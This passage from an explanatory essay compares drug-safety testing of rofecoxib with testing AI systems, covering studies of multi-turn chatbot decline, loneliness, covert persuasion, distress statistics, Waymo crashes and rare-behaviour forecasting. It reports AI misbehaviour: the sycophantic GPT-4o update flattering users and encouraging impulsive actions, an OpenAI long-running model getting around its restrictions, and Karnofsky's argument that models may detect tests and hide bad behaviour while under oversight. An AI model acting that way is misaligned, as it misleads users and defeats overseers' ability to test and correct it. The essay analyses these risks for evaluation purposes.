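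Replies can also get worse when the user has no harmful goal. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) simulated children who asked repeated follow-up questions. Reply quality often declined, even when a model had scored well on a single question. Three of the four models with the steepest declines were small, so the most capable chatbots may do better.

Ordinary tasks show a similar gap. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models on six kinds of task, including writing code and database queries. The researchers split instructions that fit in one message across several messages. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only when Jay will be ready for the snowball fight, then adds one fact per message.

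The average score fell from 90% to 65%, a relative drop of 28%. The paper's abstract gives 39%, presumably because it averages the results differently. The models' best attempts were only slightly worse than before, but the gap between their best and worst attempts widened considerably. The models guessed at missing details, offered complete solutions too early and then kept relying on those solutions after receiving new facts.

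Two messages from the user were enough to produce the drop. Earlier tests missed it because they supplied all the information at once. Laban and colleagues think real conversations would go worse than their simulated ones, in which the user always ended up providing everything the model needed.

Later work suggests that developers can fix much of this. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the drop comes from models misreading what the user wants, not from lost ability. Their method reduced the drop significantly. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained fairly small models to reach 92% to 100% of their single-message performance, but noted that even the most advanced models still had the gap.

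OpenAI also reported progress in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), estimating that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. That is encouraging, but OpenAI designed and scored the test itself. In 2026 it still described recognising "risk that only becomes clear over time" as a difficult, long-term challenge.

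### Weeks of use by one person

Even a long conversation cannot show whether someone becomes lonelier over a month. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI studied this. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups. The groups combined three ways of communicating (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). According to a second paper from the trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), the personal and non-personal groups received a set topic each day, while the open-ended groups could talk about anything.

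The researchers measured loneliness, social contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, and found no significant differences between the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes. Heavy use may be harmful, but lonely people may also turn to a chatbot more often. The trial assigned people to a voice and a topic, not to an amount of use, so it could not establish whether heavy use caused the worse outcomes.

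The first version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* acknowledges a limitation of the trial, which is that everyone in it used ChatGPT. If all nine versions of ChatGPT increased loneliness equally, comparing them would show no difference, just as a trial of rofecoxib against diclofenac could not show that both drugs cause heart attacks.

The trial could also have missed small differences. It had about 327 people for each way of communicating. A simple comparison between two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary). Adjusting for people's scores at the start would raise that chance somewhat.

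In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared people using AI with people not using it. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 to stop using AI assistants for two weeks and 319 to stop for one day. Software blocked access to more than 30 assistants.

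Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group (P = 0.03). People in that group also saw others in person more often. The difference in daily social contact grew over the two weeks, so a trial of two or three days would probably have understated it. The researchers found no significant effect on mood or general well-being.

Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. By then 24% of the two-week group and 34% of the one-day group were missing from the survey, which could have biased the result. The original reduction in loneliness was larger among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but it did not depend on how much time they spent with AI each day.

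This is the best evidence here that ordinary chatbot use makes some people lonelier, but the effect is small. Participants also knew whether they had access to AI, unlike patients in a placebo-controlled drug trial, who do not know whether they are taking the drug. Some participants may have reported feeling less lonely because they expected to, or may have made a special effort to see friends.

The longest of these studies, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who were heavily engaged with the chatbots at the second survey tended to spend less time with other people and have lower well-being.

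This result cannot show which came first, because the second survey measured all three at the same time. Engagement at the first survey had no significant direct link with well-being a year later. Also, 63% of the original group did not complete the second survey, and those who dropped out may have been doing better or worse than those who stayed.

Longer trials can reveal benefits as well as harms. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial of an AI system designed to support students' mental health. Students who used it reported more positive emotions than the control group by week 4, and the difference had grown by week 6. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but it fell faster among students who used the AI. Without the control group, the researchers could have mistaken the whole decline for an effect of the AI. This system had a different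 purpose from a general chatbot, so its benefits do not contradict Zhao and colleagues' result.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Short experiments on political persuasion have found large effects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI models with champion debaters and professional political canvassers in nearly 20,000 conversations. The models shifted people's views by about 5 percentage points more than the human experts did. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that there is no comparable evidence of AI changing people's minds outside studies. This is a reason to doubt that the effects occur there too, but a shift of a point or two would be hard to distinguish from the usual movement of public opinion.

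Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied the question over a longer period in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

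Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. If the groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations, so the covert effect could be zero or a few times larger than estimated. It is still clearly much smaller than the effect of the open conversation.

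Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the threat to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force people into a persuasive conversation. Testing a single conversation guaranteed that exposure, so it measured the chatbot's effect on people who took part, but not how often people would have such a conversation in ordinary use.

The result does not show that people would resist larger amounts of covert persuasion. Someone who rarely discusses economic policy with a chatbot would have encountered few of its arguments in eight weeks. A chatbot that kept raising the subject might have had more effect, though users might also have noticed. The chatbot in this experiment argued against each person's existing view, so it pushed people on opposite sides in opposite directions. If a widely used chatbot pushed everyone in the same direction, a single percentage point could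 decide a close election.

### Rare problems among 800 million users

Some problems are too rare to appear in any of these trials. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated the share of ChatGPT users who showed certain signs of distress or attachment in a given week. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The table converts these shares into numbers of people and shows the number expected in a trial of 981 users.

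| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Number among 800 million | Expected number among 981 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.7 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 |

Some people belong to more than one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once. Many people probably show these signs week after week, so multiplying by 52 would overstate the number of people affected in a year.

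The counts are uncertain because even a very accurate detector makes many mistakes when looking for something rare. OpenAI acknowledged this and said it accepts some false alarms to find more real cases. If a detector wrongly flagged 7 in every 10,000 people without psychosis or mania, it would produce the whole 0.07% even if nobody had either condition.

Even a perfect count would not show how many of these people ChatGPT had harmed. OpenAI pointed out that mental distress exists in every society, so a service with hundreds of millions of users will have many users in distress. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need the rate of distress among similar people who do not use a chatbot, which OpenAI did not give.

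Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of users go through a period of suicidal planning at some point in the year, that each period lasts eight weeks, and that everyone affected tells ChatGPT about it every week. In any given week, 1% × 8/52, or 0.15%, of users would show signs of planning. This would match OpenAI's figure even if ChatGPT had caused none of the cases. If only a third of these people told ChatGPT, they would account for only 0.05% of users, and the remaining 0.10% in OpenAI's figure would need another explanation.

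The background rate among chatbot users may also differ from that in the general population. People in distress may be especially likely to seek out a chatbot, or ChatGPT may attract younger people, whose rates of mental illness differ from older people's. So a higher rate among users than among non-users would not prove that ChatGPT caused the difference. A transcript can show that ChatGPT gave a dangerous answer, but not what the person would have done without it.

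The figures are compatible with ChatGPT either raising or lowering the rate of suicidal planning. If it raised the rate by 10%, about 109,000 of the 1.2 million people would not have shown these signs that week without it. If it lowered the rate by 10%, about 133,000 more people would have shown them without it. The third row of the table is different, because nobody can be attached to ChatGPT without using it. The open question for that row is whether the attachment harms people or replaces other relationships.

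A randomised trial could show whether AI use raises the rate of psychosis or mania above the background rate, but it would have to be very large. Under the formula used earlier for drug trials, it would need 65 cases to have a good chance of detecting a doubled risk. If 0.07% of the comparison group showed signs of psychosis or mania in the week studied, that would require about 62,000 people. Detecting a 10% increase would require about 4.7 million.

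ChatGPT's responses to people in distress are easier to measure. OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations and scored the responses automatically. By this scoring, the updated version gave the desired kind of response 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version, which the public had been using. OpenAI chose hard cases on purpose, so the 27% does not describe ordinary conversations. Still, the company had released a model that often did badly on these cases. It did not say until October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models.

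### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by 27 April, and the next day OpenAI began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

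Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations had raised no major concern, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The main problem was what OpenAI measured, though more users or a longer trial might have helped. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and people may well approve of a model that flatters them. OpenAI thinks user approval helped cause the sycophancy, because the update had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A larger trial that measured only approval could have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

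The problem also became obvious within days, which suggests that it was present from the start. But the update reached very many people before OpenAI withdrew it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. The company warned that such behaviour could affect mental health and encourage emotional over-reliance or risky actions, but published no estimate of how many people the update had harmed.

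## How far does the rofecoxib case carry over to testing AI?

The comparison works best for harms that also occur without AI, such as loneliness or faulty code. For both painkillers and chatbots, detecting an excess of such harms requires a comparison group. The comparison works less well for timing, because a developer can run an AI system millions of times in a day and withdraw an update almost as quickly. An AI model may also behave differently when it detects a test, a problem with no counterpart in the rofecoxib case.

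### Learning from failures

Put as an argument, the concern about AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers correct an AI system mainly by observing its failures.
2. Some failures appear only with long or very wide use, or look like ordinary errors.
3. Use of the system grows faster than people can recognise those failures.
4. So the correction can come after the system has done great harm.

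Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* that an AI system can pass its tests and still be dangerous. It may have learned to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up, or it may behave well only while people can still shut it down. The systems available for testing may be too weak to show the behaviour that matters, and later systems may be so capable that lessons from earlier ones no longer apply.

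Karnofsky contrasts AI with cars and medicines, for which tests give fairly good evidence about real use. He adds in a footnote that each stage of drug testing reasonably predicts the next. That was only partly true of rofecoxib, because the early trials correctly predicted that it would relieve pain and cause fewer ulcers but could not show what it did to the heart. Rofecoxib supports the contrast in another way, since the drug acted the same whether or not researchers were watching, and one long placebo-controlled trial was enough to reveal the harm.

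The computer scientist Boaz Barak is more optimistic in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). He sees some truth in the idea that safety will improve as AI takes on more important work, because people will then pay for it. But he adds that markets and technical safety work both take time, and AI may advance faster than either. Eliezer Yudkowsky goes much further in *AGI Ruin*, arguing that events may unfold too quickly for people to react at all. His claim is about AI far more capable than humans, so the rofecoxib case offers little evidence for or against it.

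OpenAI defends learning from release in *How we think about safety and alignment*, saying that it cannot assume theory will predict every future problem, so it has to test systems in the real world. Its best example is in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). During limited internal use, a model built to work alone for long periods sometimes got around its restrictions, which OpenAI's existing tests had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole run instead of single actions. It then restored limited access.

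Gradual release worked here, since a small group of users ran into the problem before a large one could. But the failures were easy to recognise once someone looked, and in one case the output openly described what the model was doing. When a 70-year-old with arthritis has a heart attack, it is much harder to recognise that the drug caused it.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, thinks the company's reasoning favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025). That standard would have kept rofecoxib on sale after VIGOR, because the trial had found a large difference with two possible explanations. OpenAI's pause in 2026 counts somewhat against Brundage's reading, because the company acted without waiting for a serious harm. However, a company gives up much less by pausing an internal tool than by withdrawing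 a product.

### Does use outrun recognition?

Developers rely heavily on observed failures, but they have other evidence too. Experiments on prostacyclin had suggested a heart risk before anyone saw an excess of heart attacks among people taking rofecoxib. A similar warning about an AI system might come from interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings. Karnofsky thinks this research could help detect deception. Such evidence can justify a targeted test even if it is too weak to justify stopping a release.

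Studies of chatbots provide good evidence that the premise about hidden failures holds for long conversations. Failures that look like ordinary errors are harder to study. Suppose human programmers introduce a security flaw in 1% of their changes to a program, and an AI system does so in 1.2% of its changes. Researchers would need about 940 flaws to have a good chance of detecting the difference, according to the power formula used for drug trials. To find that many, they would have to examine about 86,000 changes, half of them made by people.

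A popular AI system could quickly produce its half of those changes. Finding the flaws would take longer, because someone has to examine each change carefully. A flaw is also harder to recognize than a heart attack and can go unnoticed for years.

The premise about growth holds only for some harms. If a harm begins with first use, faster growth also brings evidence faster, because detecting a doubled risk takes about 65 cases whether they accumulate over three years or three days. Faster growth makes matters worse when part of the delay is fixed, for example because people need months to investigate reports and decide what to do.

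If a service starts with a million users and doubles in size every month, it will have 64 million users when the first million reach six months of use. A harm that takes six months to appear would only then start to show. Withdrawing the service at that point would protect nearly all users if the harm depends on continued use, but it may come too late for many if the damage has been building up unseen, like plaque in an artery.

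The rofecoxib case supports the argument less well than it first seems to. The drug was on sale for 64 months, but VIGOR's first results came out after ten. Most of the delay came after there was good reason to suspect a heart risk, and during that time nobody ran a trial designed to confirm it or rule it out. Slower sales growth would have reduced the harm during those years, but it would not have shown any sooner whether the risk was real.

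### Problems that drug and AI testing share

Drug trials and AI tests both use stand-ins for the outcomes that matter. Ulcers seen through an endoscope were a good stand-in for serious stomach trouble, as VIGOR confirmed, but counting them could not reveal heart attacks. User approval was a similar stand-in for the GPT-4o update of April 2025, and it could not reveal that the model was flattering people.

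Automatic scoring makes this problem more likely. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises a report from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to the article, training has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Testing has the same bias, because checking whether a program runs is easier than finding out whether its users can still maintain it two years later.

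The closest parallel is the lack of a suitable comparison group. VIGOR had no placebo group, and OpenAI's estimates of distress among ChatGPT users have no matching figure for similar people who don't use a chatbot. A larger sample would make either result more precise, but it would not show whether the drug caused the heart attacks or whether the chatbot caused the distress.

Developers also interpret their own data. Merck decided which deaths to count in its Alzheimer's trials and told the FDA that the differences in deaths were probably due to chance. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access to the long-running model. It did not say how many runs this covered. If there were 300 runs, the true rate of serious incidents could still be about 1 in 100, just as a side effect that never appeared in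 a trial of 300 patients could still affect about 1 in 100.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these failures when it could have said nothing, but outsiders cannot calculate how often they happen from a description of examples.

### Where an AI system differs from a pill

Running a thousand copies of a model for one day each provides a thousand days of exposure, but it doesn't show how the model behaves on its second day. A drug trial that enrols more people for the same short period has a similar limit. Parallel runs are still excellent for finding rare failures that can occur at any time.

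But AI testers can sometimes test the effects of long use quickly, which drug researchers cannot. A model's internal parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so a long conversation mainly changes the text the model has received. A tester can supply a month's worth of messages in an afternoon. This can reveal failures that depend on the length of a conversation, if the simulated messages resemble real ones. Testers cannot simulate effects on people this way, such as how a month of conversations changes someone's friendships.

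Models also change too fast for long trials. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that pace, a company would release about 22 models in the four and a half years between APPROVe's first enrolment and the withdrawal of Vioxx. A three-year trial of one model would end long after most people had stopped using the model.

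That answer might still be useful, because successive models often share training methods and purposes. A harm found in one is a reason to look for it in the next, much as rofecoxib's harm raised questions about other painkillers. Researchers can also study the general practice of using AI assistants instead of a single product. Zhao and colleagues asked people to stop using all AI assistants for two weeks, and a trial like that remains relevant when one assistant is updated. But the GPT-4o episode shows that a single update can noticeably change a model's behaviour, so good results from an old version do not prove that a new one is safe.

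Drug sales usually build up over months or years, while an AI update can reach every user within days. If everyone gets it at once, no one is left on the old version for comparison. But developers control distribution, so they can correct a mistake faster. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day. It could also have given the update to a random tenth of users at first, leaving the rest as a comparison group.

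The most important difference is that an AI model, unlike a drug, may recognise that it is being tested. Karnofsky cites Volkswagen as a precedent. The company programmed its diesel engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxides. Karnofsky suggests that regulators caught this because they could test cars on real roads and work out how the software detected a test. An AI model's internal workings are much harder to understand, and nobody can safely give it a real opportunity to take control from people.

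Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 real tasks, but detects every test and never misbehaves in one. A thousand clean test runs would suggest a failure rate below about 0.3%, and a million would suggest a rate below about 0.0003%. The second figure is far more reassuring, but the true rate in use is 0.1%, more than 300 times as high. The additional runs give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in tests, but they don't measure how it behaves in use.

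Karnofsky points out that training can produce the same misleading result. If developers penalise deception and then see less of it, the model may have become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when someone will catch it. The failures OpenAI described in 2026 were fairly open, but that is weak evidence against hidden ones, because open failures are the easiest to find.

### 275 million miles

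Driverless cars show how much exposure it takes to measure a rare harm. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by the RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock, examined how far a fleet would have to drive to show it was as safe as human drivers. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven.

If R is the chance of getting through one mile without a death, the chance of getting through n miles is R to the power of n. To have 95% confidence that the fleet's death rate is no higher than the human rate, this chance must be no more than 5% at the human rate. Solving for n gives

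n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(R) = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The calculation assumes that nobody dies. By the same method, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two deaths raise it to about 580 million.

This test is hard to pass. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would drive 275 million miles without a death only 5% of the time. Even a fleet with an 80% lower death rate would succeed only about 55% of the time. The table shows Kalra and Paddock's results for more common outcomes and for the harder task of showing a 20% improvement with 80% statistical power.

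| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without a single event to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a 20% lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

By June 2026, the taxi company Waymo had logged 271.3 million miles with no human driver. In its published analysis, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same cities. That is 82% fewer, or about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020.

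With so many events, chance cannot explain the difference. The choice of benchmark matters more. Waymo raised the human rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes never reach police records. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be roughly 74%. It also gave more weight to human crash rates in the areas where its cars drive most, but lacked the data to adjust for time of day. These weaknesses are usual in a comparison without random assignment, and they are unlikely to explain a fivefold difference.

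Waymo's cars also had about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. The reduction is between about 85% and 99%, allowing for chance in such a small count.

The same miles are too few to show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance. Even if Waymo's cars had caused none, the distance would be just short of the 275 million miles required. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistical comparison and does not report deaths separately. The large fall in serious crashes makes fewer deaths likely, but serious crashes are only a stand-in for deaths. Waymo also simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its own system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started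 them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

The analysis covers surface streets only, because Waymo has driven few miles on freeways. It also combines many versions of the software, which increases statistical power but could hide a bad update. Suppose a new version doubled Waymo's rate of injury crashes. After 10 million miles it would have had about 13 such crashes instead of 7, and a standard test would detect the increase about two times in three. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so they could cover that distance in a few weeks. An update that increased only deaths could go undetected for years.

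### Ways of finding rare or slow harms

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets for language models usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. A failure that occurs once in a million queries would almost certainly not appear in a test of 1,000, but would occur about 1,000 times in a billion queries.

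Their method gets more information from each test query. Instead of recording only whether one answer was bad, they estimate the probability p that the query produces a bad answer. They then look at the riskiest queries and use the pattern among them to predict how risky the worst query will be in a much larger set. The prediction assumes that for the worst of n queries,

−ln p = A × n^(−k),

where A and k are constants fitted to the ten riskiest queries in the test.

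For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries produces a bad answer once in 10,000 tries, and the worst of 1,000 queries does so once in 1,000 tries. These probabilities are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with every tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will produce a bad answer about once in 180 tries, and the worst of a million about once in 18. A tester who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no bad answers.

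Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time.

Even a forecast accurate only to within a factor of ten can warn a developer about a failure that ordinary testing would miss. The method suits harms that are rare, recognisable and present from the start. It assumes that the test queries resemble real ones, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that even data from a trial release do not account for changes over time. It therefore cannot predict a delayed harm, or one that the model conceals during tests. It also cannot detect a higher than expected rate of depression among users, because no single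 answer counts as the failure.

A staged release with a comparison group is a better way to detect an excess of common problems. A developer gives a new version to some users chosen at random, leaves the others on the old one and compares the outcomes in the two groups. Large services have an advantage because they have so many users. Detecting a 10% increase in signs of psychosis or mania would require about 4.7 million people, which is more than most clinical trials could enroll but less than 1% of ChatGPT's users in late 2025.

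METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) shows the design on a small scale. METR randomly assigned people to work with one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, for eight hours on the same programming problem. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The trial measured a benefit, but researchers could use the same method to count security flaws or test how well people understood the finished program.

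A staged release catches harm that begins at once, including harm that looks like ordinary bad luck. It can also catch delayed harm if the developer keeps some users on the old version for months, though those users then miss any improvements. It cannot reveal harm that both versions cause equally, just as a trial comparing rofecoxib with diclofenac cannot reveal a risk that both drugs share equally. Finding that harm requires a group that uses neither version. A staged release also misses harm that spreads between groups, such as a security flaw in code that everyone shares. A company that suspects a danger should not expose users to it without their consent.

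Long-run tests are meant to catch failures that develop during a task, but current ones are short compared with the time the harms at issue take to develop. METR rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and a model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes about half the time. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks in its original set took people eight hours or less. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's results that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America, they added more open-ended tasks and others that would take people far longer than the originals.

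A time horizon describes how long a task would take a person, not how long anyone observed the model, which may finish much sooner. The figures are also imprecise. Cotra, who works at METR, said in March 2026, before the update, that there were few very long tasks and that people often had to guess how long these would take. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although their doubling rate was much more stable.

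METR designed these tasks to measure ability, not as safety trials, but they show roughly how long a task testers can currently set and score. OpenAI's internal model could work for days or even weeks, and the company's tests for shorter tasks missed the model's failures. New tests based on those incidents should catch similar failures, but not necessarily new kinds. No test of a model working alone can show what happens to the people who rely on it for a year.

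Incident reports can reveal rare failures that nobody thought to test for, if someone recognises them. To calculate a failure rate from these reports, researchers also need to know how much people used the system. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety faced this problem in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. The institute examined 736 crashes on public roads in which a car's automation was engaged, and judged that 89 involving Waymo, 50 involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox were serious enough to report to the police.

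Waymo had the most crashes on those counts, but the institute could not calculate crash rates for the other companies because it had mileage only for Waymo. Waymo had 64 of its crashes in driverless operation, over about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million miles. If another company had 10 crashes in 2 million miles, its rate would be almost four times as high.

For chatbots, the equivalent of mileage might be the number of conversations, or the number of people who used a system for at least six months. A higher rate of reports among long-term users could reveal a delayed harm. But people who keep using a product differ from those who stop, as the patients who stayed on rofecoxib did. Reports will also miss extra cases of common problems if nobody blames the chatbot for them, however accurately the company counts its users.

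Outside access to a developer's data lets someone with less at stake choose the comparison and check the count, though it does not catch any particular kind of harm. Waymo publishes its crash list and mileage for download, so other researchers can repeat its calculations. AI companies have given outsiders more limited access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR examine internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster.

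That reason may be sincere, since the evidence concerned research methods, but readers cannot see the material and have to trust METR's judgement of it. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. When Merck gave the FDA a lower count of deaths in the Alzheimer's trials in July 2001, the FDA had no notice that the count was incomplete, and it did not receive the fuller count until 2003.
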